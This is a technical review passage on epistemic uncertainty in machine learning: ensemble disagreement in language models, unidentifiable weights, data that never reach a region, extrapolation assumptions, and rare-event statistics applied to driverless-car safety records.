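The ensemble therefore underestimated even the variance, and its epistemic estimate was also smaller than the squared bias. More data did reduce the average bias by about a third and roughly halve the error in the noise estimate. Jiménez and colleagues say that additional data do not correct the noise estimate on the difficult left side, but their largest sample size was 500, so we don't know whether the error would persist with 50,000.

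They found a weaker effect on records of New York taxi trips. They trained a deep ensemble on 1% of about 1.2 million trips and compared its noise estimate with the estimate from networks trained on all the trips. The average variances were almost identical, at 0.1222 and 0.1218, although the gap was larger where the model was less accurate. This comparison would miss any bias that remained in the networks trained on all the trips, because their noise estimate would contain it too.

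For safety-critical uses, they recommend checking bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. The lower-bound reading suits deep ensembles but not every method. With 100 artificial examples, two of their Bayesian methods gave average epistemic variances of 2.1 and 4.2, many times larger than the real variance and squared bias combined.

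### Visible and invisible uncertainty in language models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much of the knowledge missing from language models shows up as disagreement. A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Even a perfect model would have some loss, E, because people can continue a sentence in more than one way. The team treats the loss above E, called the reducible loss, as epistemic uncertainty. This interpretation requires the models to be well calibrated, and in the team's tests, correcting for poor calibration improved the loss very little.

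They pool an ensemble's predictions by averaging the members' log probabilities and rescaling. If L̄ is the members' average loss and L_ens is the loss of the pooled prediction, then

$$\underbrace{\bar L - E}_{\text{reducible loss}} = \underbrace{\bar L - L_{\text{ens}}}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{ens}} - E}_{\text{invisible}}$$

The visible part is the improvement from pooling. It equals the average KL divergence from the pooled prediction to the members' predictions, so it is zero when they all agree. The invisible part is the error that remains after pooling, including every mistake the members share.

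For example, eight 405-million-parameter versions of Pythia, an openly available language model, had an average loss of 0.588 nats per byte of text (roughly one character). Pooling their predictions reduced the loss to 0.562. If the floor is 0.334, the reducible loss is 0.254, and pooling removed only 0.026 of it. Corrected for the small number of versions, the visible share of the reducible loss is about 12%.

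The team repeated this with several model families, using web pages collected in August 2026 so that the models were less likely to have seen the text in training. The Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi ensembles contain models trained from different random seeds. DataDecide has two sets, one trained on the web collection C4 and the other on Dolma, a broader mixture. The Qwen ensembles pair similar-sized models from two generations. The team trained the character-level models itself. Both parts fell approximately as power laws as the models grew. The exponents below are given without their minus signs and describe the effect of the number of parameters, not of data alone.

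| Family | Parameters | Visible exponent | Invisible exponent | Fall in visible part with ten times the parameters | Fall in invisible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 405 million | 0.200 | 0.285 | 37% | 48% |
| DataDecide, C4 | 76 million to 1.3 billion | 0.162 | 0.240 | 31% | 43% |
| DataDecide, Dolma | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 0.152 | 0.256 | 30% | 45% |
| Qwen pairs | 0.5 billion to 15 billion | 0.118 | 0.276 | 24% | 47% |
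| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 0.200 | 0.326 | 37% | 53% |
| Character-level | 0.9 million to 170 million | 0.082 | 0.170 | 17% | 32% |

The invisible part fell faster than the visible part in every family, so the visible share grew. With the floor at 0.334, the visible share rose from 8% to 12% in Pythia between 14 million and 405 million parameters, and from 9% to 14% across the Delphi sizes. Even in the largest Delphi models, about 86% of the estimated missing knowledge produced no disagreement. Extrapolating to a trillion parameters gives a visible share between 13% and 33%, depending on the family.

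The exponents are not reliable to three decimal places. Adding the two smallest model sizes lowers Pythia's visible exponent from 0.200 to 0.138. In some families, including Delphi, the larger models also trained on more text, so their exponents combine the effects of size and data.

Whether the visible share grows with size also depends on the floor, which nobody knows. The team's best estimate is 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. The top of the range is the lowest loss any model in the study achieved, so a better model could only lower it. If the true floor were below about 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the family, the visible share in the public models would shrink with size. As a separate check, the team used a stronger model in place of the unknown true probabilities, and the visible share again generally rose with size. The visible exponents don't depend on the floor,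 because it cancels when one loss is subtracted from another.

### Why a flat disagreement curve can mislead

More data can sometimes reduce invisible uncertainty. This uncertainty includes errors caused by a network's limited size, as well as errors about facts that no member learned because none saw enough relevant text. In the straight-line example, more data could not reduce the invisible error at all, but in a language model it may reduce a good part of it.

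Disagreement among the character-level models levelled off at about 25 bytes of training text per parameter, but the models kept learning from additional text. Calibration results from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues imply that, for the largest of these models, the ensemble's reducible loss fell by about a fifth as the text grew from 25 to 200 bytes per parameter. Almost none of this improvement appeared as a change in disagreement.

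This is why the team reads the scaling curves of Rosso and colleagues as showing only the visible part. A falling curve shows that networks of one fixed design increasingly agree with one another. To tell whether they are also approaching the truth, researchers need a measure of error that doesn't depend on agreement, such as held-out loss together with an estimate of the floor.

How an ensemble is built also affects how much uncertainty it can reveal. To save money, developers sometimes train one model part of the way and then branch it into several copies, which continue with the data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that branching halfway through training loses about 63% of the disagreement that independently trained models would show. When they rewarded the members for disagreeing, disagreement rose, but the individual models got worse, which largely cancelled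 the benefit of pooling them. Much of the added disagreement therefore came from new errors rather than from exposing existing ones.

### Weights that never settle

A model family can also include many weight settings that produce the true function. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. When such a network has more units than it needs, unlimited data can determine its function completely and still leave its weights uncertain.

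Suppose the true relation is 4·max(0, x). One unit can produce it with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 2. Two units can produce the same function if one has both weights equal to 1, contributing max(0, x), and the other has both weights equal to √3, contributing 3·max(0, x). The squared weights sum to 8 in both cases, so a standard bell-shaped prior centred on zero gives both arrangements the same probability density. Any other split between the two units also preserves the function and the density if each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 2 times the square root of its share.

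When two units share the work of one, no number of examples can favour one division of that work over another. Rügamer derives the distribution over divisions that remains in the limit of unlimited data. If the network has a single input, every division from 0% to 100% is equally probable. With five inputs, an even division is the most probable, but each unit's share still has a standard deviation of about 0.19. These exact results apply to networks with one hidden layer and the type of prior the derivation assumes. Deeper networks have further redundancies that the theory does not describe.

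Experiments on artificial data agreed with the theory. Rügamer generated data from a network with 5 units and fitted networks with 5 to 40 units to between 64 and 16,384 examples. In the 5-unit networks, predictions converged to the true function as the number of examples grew, while the variance of the weights across equivalent arrangements stayed constant. That variance came entirely from the different orders in which the same 5 units could appear. In the larger networks, the division of work among units closely matched the predicted distribution.

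This uncertainty is real, but it concerns only which weights generated the data. It does not reflect missing knowledge of how inputs relate to outputs, so these results do not undermine the claim that more data reduces uncertainty about predictions.

The spread of the weights does matter for methods that work on them directly. In continual learning, for example, a network learns several tasks in sequence, and some methods estimate which weights are important to earlier tasks and protect them. Rügamer found that redundant units distorted these estimates and restricted updates too much, and that correcting for the redundancy helped the network adapt. Similar problems can arise when compressing a network or interpreting its individual units.

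Uncertainty about a model's weights leaves its predictions unaffected only if all the weights consistent with the data give the same prediction for every input the model will receive. Suppose all training inputs are positive and the network contains the unit max(0, −x). This unit outputs zero for every training example, so the data do not constrain its outgoing weight, but that weight affects the prediction for every negative input.

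## When the training data never reach a region

The argument that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty assumes that the predictions are identifiable and that the data come from the situations where people will need predictions. Both assumptions may fail when some weights matter only for inputs outside the support of the training data. Young uses an example with only two possible inputs to prove how badly the argument can fail without these assumptions.

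### A hidden bit and a run of coin tosses

The inputs are 0 and 1. A fair coin toss, made before any data exist, permanently sets a hidden bit J to 0 or 1. At input 0, every label is a fresh coin toss, independent of J. At input 1, the label always equals J. All the training examples have input 0, but the developer needs a prediction at input 1.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Before any data arrive, J = 0 and J = 1 are equally probable.
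2. Each training label has a probability of one half under either value of J. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds between the two values by one each time, and they are still 1 to 1 after n examples, for any n.
3. The prediction at input 1 is therefore 50%, with an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Someone who knew J would predict the label with certainty, so the aleatoric part is zero and all 0.693 nats are epistemic.
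4. A single example at input 1 reveals J, and the uncertainty there falls to zero.

The example is artificial, but the proof works for any unknown that affects outputs only outside the support. Suppose a medicine's effect on infants depends on an enzyme that makes no difference in adults. If every trial enrols only adults, larger trials will not show what the medicine does to infants.

Young concludes that calling an uncertainty reducible makes no sense without naming a way of collecting data, and therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into two kinds. Unlimited further examples from the same source would remove sample-reducible uncertainty. Mechanism-reducible uncertainty would remain after all those examples, but data gathered in a different way or place would remove it. In the example, aleatoric and sample-reducible uncertainty are both zero, and all 0.693 nats are mechanism-reducible.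 That amount depends on which other sources one allows. If nobody can ever observe input 1, the uncertainty there is still epistemic, but no available method reduces it.

The example also shows that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the usual measure of it. Uncertainty is defined as epistemic if more training data would remove it, so none of the uncertainty at input 1 is epistemic, and with only two categories it would all have to be aleatoric. But when uncertainty is measured by mutual information, all of it is epistemic and none is aleatoric. Young's theorem is that no classification can satisfy both the definition and the measure, and one such case is enough to prove it.

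### Ten targeted examples or millions of random ones

Real labels are noisy, and real gaps in the data often contain a few examples. To model label noise, suppose that the label at input 1 equals J only 90% of the time. Even someone who knew J would then face 0.325 nats of aleatoric uncertainty. The other 0.368 nats are epistemic, and examples at input 0 still don't reduce them.

If the developer collects k examples at input 1, Young shows that the remaining epistemic uncertainty U satisfies

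$$0.184 \times 0.36^k \;\le\; U \;\le\; 0.6^k$$

The 0.6 is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, 2√(0.1 × 0.9), which measures how much the label distributions under J = 0 and J = 1 overlap. It would be 1 if the distributions were identical and 0 if a single label always revealed J. The 0.36 is its square, and 0.184 is half of 0.368. For ten examples, the upper limit is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006 nats.

Now suppose instead that the developer keeps sampling at random, and that a share η of the examples happens to fall at input 1. Averaging the bounds above over the number of such examples gives

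$$0.184\,(1 - 0.64\,\eta)^n \;\le\; U \;\le\; (1 - 0.4\,\eta)^n$$

With one example in a million at input 1, the lower bound stays above 0.092 nats until n reaches about 780,000. The upper bound falls to 0.006 nats only when n reaches about 12.8 million. The bounds are loose, so the table also gives the exact values.

| Data collected | Young's bound (nats) | Exact value (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of examples at input 0 | 0.368 exactly | 0.368 |
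| 780,000 random examples, one in a million at input 1 | At least 0.092 | About 0.23 |
| 12.8 million random examples, one in a million at input 1 | At most 0.006 | About 0.0009 |
| 10 examples at input 1 | At most 0.006 | About 0.0008 |

The 780,000 random examples reduce U so little because there is a 46% chance that none of them falls at input 1. Mathematically, the claim that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty holds for every η above zero, because U approaches zero as n grows. But a developer with a fixed budget of n examples will probably get none from a region that receives much less than one example in n, just as if the region were outside the support.

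### When data from the covered region raise the measure

Young also derives an exact formula for how much a new observation Z reduces the epistemic uncertainty about an outcome Y. On average, given the existing data D, the reduction is

$$I(J; Z \mid D) \;-\; I(J; Z \mid Y, D)$$

The first term measures how much Z reveals about J, and the second measures how much Z would reveal about J to someone who already knew the outcome Y. In the noiseless example, the first term is ln 2 and the second is zero for an observation at input 1. Both terms are zero for an observation at input 0.

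The difference can also be negative. For example, a staircase lamp with one switch upstairs and one downstairs is lit when exactly one of them is on. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, knowing the position J of the upstairs switch alone does not help predict the lamp, so the mutual information between J and the lamp is zero. After someone checks the downstairs switch, J determines whether the lamp is lit, and the mutual information rises to ln 2, even though the check revealed nothing about J.

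A common rule in active learning is to pick the observation expected to reveal the most about the model's parameters, which corresponds to the first term alone. The rule can therefore favour an observation that doesn't improve the prediction someone needs, or even makes it worse.

To show the same effect with continuous data, Young used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. All the data lay between −3 and 3. The hidden variable J determined whether the curves' typical size stayed the same beyond that range or grew by 0.25 per unit of distance, so data inside the range could not reveal J. As the number of examples rose from 2 to 32, the mutual information between J and the outcome at x = 4 rose from 0.01154 to 0.01446 nats, or about 25%. It rose at every step, and the largest p-value for any step was 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Examples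 near the edge narrow the prediction at x = 4 under each hypothesis about J. This makes the two predictions easier to tell apart, so learning J would reduce uncertainty about the outcome by more. At x = 8 the effect was far too small to measure, and the mutual information stayed at 0.1155 nats.

More data cannot raise total uncertainty about the outcome at x = 4 on average, so any increase in the part due to J comes with at least as large a decrease in the rest. The increase therefore does not mean that the forecaster knows less. The rest includes uncertainty about the height of the curve, which this way of splitting the entropy counts as aleatoric. If epistemic uncertainty includes everything unknown about the relation between inputs and outputs, it falls on average at x = 4. In the two-region example, J is the only unknown part of the relation, and the uncertainty stays exactly flat.

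Young turns the formula into a statistical test. If covered data carry no information about J, the mutual information cannot fall as they accumulate, so a clear fall would show that they do carry some. The test compared datasets of 2 and 24 examples at x = 8, with 8,000 simulated datasets of each size. The threshold was a fall of more than 0.021 nats, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. For the process just described, none of ten runs crossed the threshold. Young then tried a process in which J sets the variance of the curves everywhere (to 1 or 4), so covered data can reveal it. All ten runs crossed the threshold, with an average fall of 0.036 nats.

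The test can show that more data help, but not that they cannot. A flat curve may mean that the data cannot help or that they help slowly. A rising curve is also inconclusive, because in a third process, where J set how quickly the curves varied, the mutual information rose until there were about 12 examples and then fell. The test also requires the true mutual information, which Young could compute because the simulation's rules were known. Ensemble disagreement cannot replace it because, as Young proves, disagreement can vanish while the true uncertainty stays the same (see *Whether a model's uncertainty estimate reveals the gap*).

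### The dispute over "reducible"

Many practitioners would say that Young has refuted a claim nobody makes. They would say "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some data, and that a single example at input 1 would count. There is good evidence for this reading. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, introduce epistemic uncertainty with a model that needs more data from new regions of the input space. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) says that theory guarantees the reduction only in the limit of infinite data, if those data sufficiently cover the input space and the learner has enough capacity.

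Young replies that this reading abandons the written definition, because it makes reducibility depend on which data one may collect. Working systems also still use the narrower reading, whether or not their designers would endorse it. Researchers validate an uncertainty estimate by showing that it shrinks as the dataset grows. Deep evidential regression, a method that estimates uncertainty with a single network, has this decline built into its formula. Some active-learning systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the usual source.

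The point about active learning is weaker than the other two. A system that can request a label for any input would request one at input 1, which would solve the problem. Young's criticism applies only when the system must choose from a pool that comes from the same source as the training data and contains no such input. The "in principle" reading keeps the definition correct, but it gives a developer no reason to expect that ten times more of the same data will help.

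Before Young, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) had tied reducibility to how data are collected. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, they define the reducible part of a prediction's uncertainty as the expected drop after unlimited new data gathered under a stated policy, so the amount can change with the policy. They note that the policy stops mattering in some restricted cases, such as when it produces dense samples across the whole input space, the Bayesian model is well specified and the updating is exact. Any error in the model or the updating brings the dependence back. Young adds a proof that the usual definition and measure conflict, and the rates at which different kinds of data remove the uncertainty.

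Gruber and colleagues offer a historical explanation for the disagreement. Earlier writers on risk counted many things as knowledge, including expert judgement, additional variables and the right choice of model. As neural networks became flexible enough to fit almost anything, researchers began to assume that the model family already contained the true relation. That left only the parameters to learn, so more training data seemed to be enough.

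In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, the structural engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) take a more relaxed view. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. By this standard, the uncertainty at input 1 is epistemic for a developer who could collect data there and aleatory for one who could not. Kirchhof and colleagues apply the idea to a chatbot that can ask its user follow-up questions. Its uncertainty about the right answer is reducible while it can ask another question and irreducible once it stops asking.

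The label still matters in practice, because Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on one another. Suppose 1,000 people rely on a prediction of "1" at input 1 in the noiseless example. If the 50% uncertainty were independent randomness, about 500 predictions would be wrong. But they all depend on the same J, so either all 1,000 are right or all are wrong. An insurer or safety engineer who treated the uncertainty as independent noise would badly underestimate the chance of a mass failure.

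Changing the definition may not end the dispute. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one giving an outcome a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1, which is the situation at input 1. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among plausible models would call it maximal, while those who define it by the number of plausible models would call it close to zero, since only two remain. Researchers who define it by the density of training data near the input would give an answer that depends on how they scale that density. Defining it by cause at least settles that the uncertainty is epistemic, but leaves open which data would remove it.

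### Extrapolation as an assumption

Real situations are seldom as unrelated to each other as Young's two inputs. The true relation often continues smoothly past the edge of the data, so a network that has learned it well inside the covered region may also predict correctly outside it. This is the best reason to expect more data to help even in a region the data never reach.

Smoothness alone does not eliminate the uncertainty, however. Suppose an output changes by at most 2 units for each unit of distance. Unlimited data can determine its value at the edge of the covered region, but 5 units farther out it could still be anywhere within 10 units of that value. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) derives conditions that guarantee successful extrapolation, which involve the smoothness of the data-generating process, how far the new input lies outside the support, and how strongly the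 shift affects the data.

The uncertainty can reach zero only if the relation inside the covered region determines the relation outside it. Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, express such an assumption by requiring the difference between the true relation and the fitted one to belong to a known, limited class of functions. Under this restriction, the mean squared error outside the covered region is at most a constant times the mean squared error inside it. The constant depends on the class and the two regions, so it can be computed without labels from the unseen region.

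The table gives the constant for predictions at x = 2 and x = 10 when the data are spread evenly from −1 to 1.

| What the difference can be | Constant at x = 2 | Constant at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A straight line | 13 | 301 |
| Any polynomial up to degree 2 | 164 | About 112,000 |
| Any polynomial up to degree 3 | 2,187 | About 43 million |
| Any function | No limit | No limit |

In the first three rows, more data from the covered region also lower the limit on the error outside it. If ten times more examples cut the squared error inside by 90%, the limit on the squared error outside also falls by 90%. In the last row, the data set no limit on the error outside, because a function can match them perfectly and take any value beyond them. Wei and colleagues therefore call extrapolation ill-posed unless the class of functions is restricted.

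One study tested extrapolation on five physical systems that change behaviour at a critical point, as a magnet does when heated enough to lose its magnetism. Each model was fitted to data from one side of the critical point and tested on the other. In the magnet, the free energy has a single minimum above the critical temperature, at zero magnetisation, and two minima below it. Polynomial regression, Gaussian processes and a related method called random Fourier features recovered the two minima from data that contained only one. Ordinary neural networks fitted the same data almost perfectly but did not recover the two minima.

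The polynomial succeeded on the magnet because, in the standard simplified theory, the free energy is a fourth-degree polynomial in the magnetisation on both sides of the critical point, so the covered side contains the information needed to predict the other. For the remaining systems, Wei and colleagues concede that they had no prior justification for assuming a low-degree polynomial, although it worked well. One exception was a layer of fluid heated from below, where an ordinary network predicted the temperature profile with the lowest error of any method, even though it did not recover the structure of the unseen phase. The Gaussian processes' uncertainty estimates followed the shape of the error in the unseen regions but were too small.

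Neural networks also rely on implicit assumptions in regions without data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes how networks of ReLU units divide the input range into pieces and fit a straight line on each. When such a network learned y = x² between −3 and 3, more examples cut its error by almost a factor of ten, mainly by improving the placement of the pieces. Beyond the data, the outermost line continues. A network that matched the curve's height and slope at x = 3 would predict 51 at x = 10, where the true value is 100, and more examples between −3 and 3 would not correct this error.

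A better assumption can greatly reduce error outside the training range without any extra data. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a network on the sine curve between −π and π and tested it from π to 3π. Its error was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside. They then trained an identical network on sin x and cos x in place of x, and the error outside fell to 0.3%. These features repeat every 2π, so the test inputs coincided with inputs the training data already covered.

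The repair works only if the true relation repeats. One ninth-degree polynomial differs from the sine curve by at most 0.007 between −π and π, but by about 800 at 3π. If the true relation had been that polynomial, the network with repeating features would have had an error of 99.8% outside the training range. Pretraining can also build in the assumption that the relation repeats. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, continued the sine curve with an error of 8.9%. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it data from the polynomial instead, it still predicted a sine curve.

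To be right in a region without training data, a network therefore needs inputs represented in a way that fits how the relation continues there, a model family that can express the relation in that representation, and training data that cover the represented inputs well enough to determine the answer. A suitable representation alone is not enough. In another test by Aguilar and colleagues, the true relation was y = x², which becomes a straight line when both variables are replaced by their logarithms. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2% outside the training range, but a neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%.

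Data from the covered region are a poor check on these assumptions. Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how reliably any test can distinguish two relations that nearly agree there. If the outputs carry noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, telling the sine curve from the ninth-degree polynomial with 95% reliability takes at least 51,000 examples between −π and π. The corresponding eleventh-degree polynomial matches the curve more closely and takes about 15 million, and higher degrees match it more closely still. At x = 4, just past the edge of the training range, 12 examples are enough to rule out the ninth-degree polynomial and about 1,100 to rule out the eleventh. Weather researchers also test models outside the covered region, by withholding the strongest storms from the training data and then testing the model on them.

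## How much data one rare event needs

Developers often can't collect examples of a rare event on demand and have to wait for it to appear in ordinary data. Young's two-input example required millions of random examples instead of ten targeted ones (see *When the training data never reach a region*). For an event inside the support of the training distribution, the wait depends mainly on p, the probability that any one example contains the event.

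### Expected counts

A dataset of n independent examples contains np occurrences of the event on average. The chance that it contains none is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

If the event appears in one example in a million, a developer who collects a million examples will get one occurrence on average, but has a 37% chance of getting none.

| Examples collected | Expected occurrences | Chance of none |
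|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 million | 1 | 37% |
| 3 million | 3 | 5% |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.005% |

One occurrence is rarely enough to learn from. A 95% chance of at least ten occurrences requires about 15.7 million examples, and the same chance of at least a hundred requires about 117 million.

These figures assume that occurrences are independent, but many rare events arrive in bursts. A storm that floods one road usually floods others nearby. If flooded roads enter the dataset 50 at a time, a million examples still contain one flooded road on average, but the chance of getting none rises from 37% to 98%. The developer would need 50 million examples to expect a single storm, and all 50 flooded roads would come from that storm.

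### The rule of three

Suppose a developer collects n examples and none of them shows the event. The event may still be possible, but it can't plausibly be common. To find the limit, set the chance of seeing none to 5% and solve for p:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The first approximation holds because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and the second because ln 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above 3/n, at least one occurrence would have turned up more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If three million independent examples contain no flooded road, the rate is therefore below one in a million, with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

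A Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior on the success rate gives almost the same answer. After n trials with no successes, 95% of the posterior lies below about 3/n.

The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one occurrence and 7.8/n after three. Measuring the rate takes far more data than bounding it. After k occurrences, the standard error is roughly 1/√k of the estimate, so reducing it to 10% of the estimate takes about 100 occurrences. For a one-in-a-million event, that means about 100 million examples.

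The rule also assumes that the rate stays the same. A limit computed from a dry year doesn't apply in a wet one.

### Knowing the rate and knowing what to do

Every example helps measure how often an event happens, but only examples that show the event give direct evidence about how to respond to it. After collecting three million examples of dry roads and none of flooded ones, a developer has good evidence that floods are rare, but the network has no flood examples to learn from.

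The effective sample size for learning the response is therefore np rather than n. In the success-rate model, 1,000 trials reduced epistemic uncertainty about the next outcome to 0.0005 nats. If only trials from a one-in-a-million situation count, reaching the same level takes about a billion examples.

Those occurrences also have to differ from one another. A flooded road may be deep or shallow, lit or dark, and fast or slow, and it may or may not have a current, traffic close behind, or a way round. These six features make 64 combinations. If all were equally common, 100 independent examples would miss about 13 of them on average, and 100 examples from one storm would probably miss more.

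Ordinary driving data can reduce the number of flood examples a network needs. A network that can already brake, judge distance and reverse may only have to learn to recognize water that is too deep to cross. How much this helps depends on whether those skills extrapolate to flooded roads, which data from dry roads can't fully test.

### The curse of rarity

Rare examples can also have little effect on training even when the dataset contains them. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, trace this to the gradient, the direction in which training should change the weights. Each training step estimates the gradient by averaging the contributions of n examples. Liu and Feng separate ordinary events from a rare set B, which has probability p. They assume that the contributions of ordinary events average to zero, so the true gradient comes entirely from B.

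They then compare two estimates. Let Xᵢ be the contribution of example i, treated as a single number for simplicity. The first estimate averages all the contributions, and the second replaces every ordinary contribution with zero:

$$\hat\mu_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i \qquad\qquad \hat\mu_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i\,\mathbf{1}[i \in B]$$

Both are correct on average. The first is never less noisy than the second, and under one further assumption their variances satisfy

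$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu_1)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu_2)} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}$$

The calculation assumes that X² is independent of whether the example is rare, so ordinary contributions are typically as large as rare ones, even though the ordinary ones cancel out. Rare examples then account for a fraction p of E[X²]. If μ is the true gradient, n times the variance of the second estimate is pE[X²] − μ². This is at most p(E[X²] − μ²), which is p times the corresponding value for the first estimate.

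The theorem concerns the ratio between noise and signal. Rarer events weaken the signal but don't make an ordinary training step noisier in absolute terms. Suppose p is one in a million, every contribution has size 1, and all the rare examples push in the same direction. The true gradient is then 0.000001. Averaging n contributions leaves noise of about 1/√n, which falls to the size of the signal only when n reaches a trillion. If the ordinary contributions are set to zero, the noise is about 0.001/√n and falls to that size at a million examples. In general, the estimate needs about 1/p² examples with the ordinary contributions included and about 1/p with them set to zero. Training can spread these examples over many steps, because some of the noise averages out across steps.

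A developer who filters for a rare event still has to gather just as much raw data, because a million examples contain only one occurrence on average. Filtering helps by keeping the other 999,999 from outweighing that occurrence.

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Liu and Feng defend it mainly for the start of training, when random initial weights produce errors of similar size everywhere. Later, a network usually fits ordinary examples well, so their gradients shrink. If the average squared contribution of an ordinary example falls to a ten-thousandth of a rare one's, the variance ratio for a one-in-a-million event drops from a million to about 100. The assumption that ordinary contributions average to zero, by contrast, is more plausible late in training, because at the start a network still has plenty to learn from ordinary examples. The factor of 1/p is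 therefore more useful as a warning of how large the problem could be than as a prediction for a particular network.

Deciding which examples belong in B is also difficult. Liu and Feng argue that, for a driverless car, B must include near misses as well as crashes, because crashes show what to penalise and near misses show which manoeuvres worked. Near misses are also usually more common than crashes, so including them raises p. But much of a crash recording may be useless, because the minutes before anything went wrong can look like ordinary driving.

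Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of filtering in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*. They trained models to predict imminent failures in two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs, where ordinary cases outnumbered failures by more than 10,000 to 1. They discarded the obviously safe cases, trained a classifier on the harder ones, and then adjusted it using only episodes that ended in failure. The adjusted classifier missed fewer failures and raised fewer false alarms than standard methods. Obviously safe cases may be harder to recognise in city traffic, which has many more variables than either task.

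### The mileage test for driverless cars

In the best-known use of the rule of three in this field, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked in 2016 how many miles of driving it would take to show that driverless cars were as safe as human drivers. US roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to cover without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, 24 hours a day, would have needed more than 12 years to drive that far.

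Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, now covers that distance much faster. Its *From the road* (2026) reports more than 4 million driverless miles a week. At that pace, it takes under 16 months to reach RAND's figure of 275 million miles. Waymo puts its total at 271.3 million miles through June 2026, so it would have passed RAND's figure in early July.

The test requires driving that distance without anyone dying. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It includes them under "serious injury or worse" and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone.

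The test of driving 275 million miles without a death is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of passing. A fleet with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance, and one with a tenth of it would have a 74% chance. Measuring a human-level death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, would take about 8.8 billion miles, enough to observe about 96 deaths.

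These calculations assume that one driver covered the whole distance, but Waymo keeps changing its software. A release in August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, records that some cars then stopped for a school bus but started moving again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo corrected the software in November, before recalling 3,067 vehicles, and reported no collisions from the fault. Miles driven before August could not have revealed the fault because the August release introduced it.

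If a new version were released every eight weeks and the mile count restarted each time, each version would cover about 32 million miles. A version with no deaths would then have a 95% upper limit of 9.4 deaths per 100 million miles, almost nine times the human rate RAND used. Pooling versions gives a much tighter limit, but that limit is valid only if safety carries over from one version to the next.

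### What Waymo's crash record can establish

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo publishes the percentage reduction in crashes and the number avoided, relative to human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from those two figures.

| Outcome, through June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
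|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Death | Not published separately | Not published separately | No conclusion yet |

Three crashes are enough to show a clear difference from the human benchmark of 58. An exact 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so if the benchmark is right, Waymo's rate of serious crashes is between 85% and 99% below the human rate.

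Waymo reports no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, but the three zero counts are not equally informative.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Human serious crashes per million miles | Expected at the human rate | Rule-of-three limit per million miles | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 10.1 | 0.04 | Under 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 3% |
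| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 15% |

In Los Angeles, the limit is less than a third of the human rate. In Atlanta, it is above the human rate, so a fleet no safer than human drivers could easily have produced the same record. Waymo's figures for Atlanta through March were even weaker evidence, with 1.2 serious crashes expected and none observed. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of recording none.

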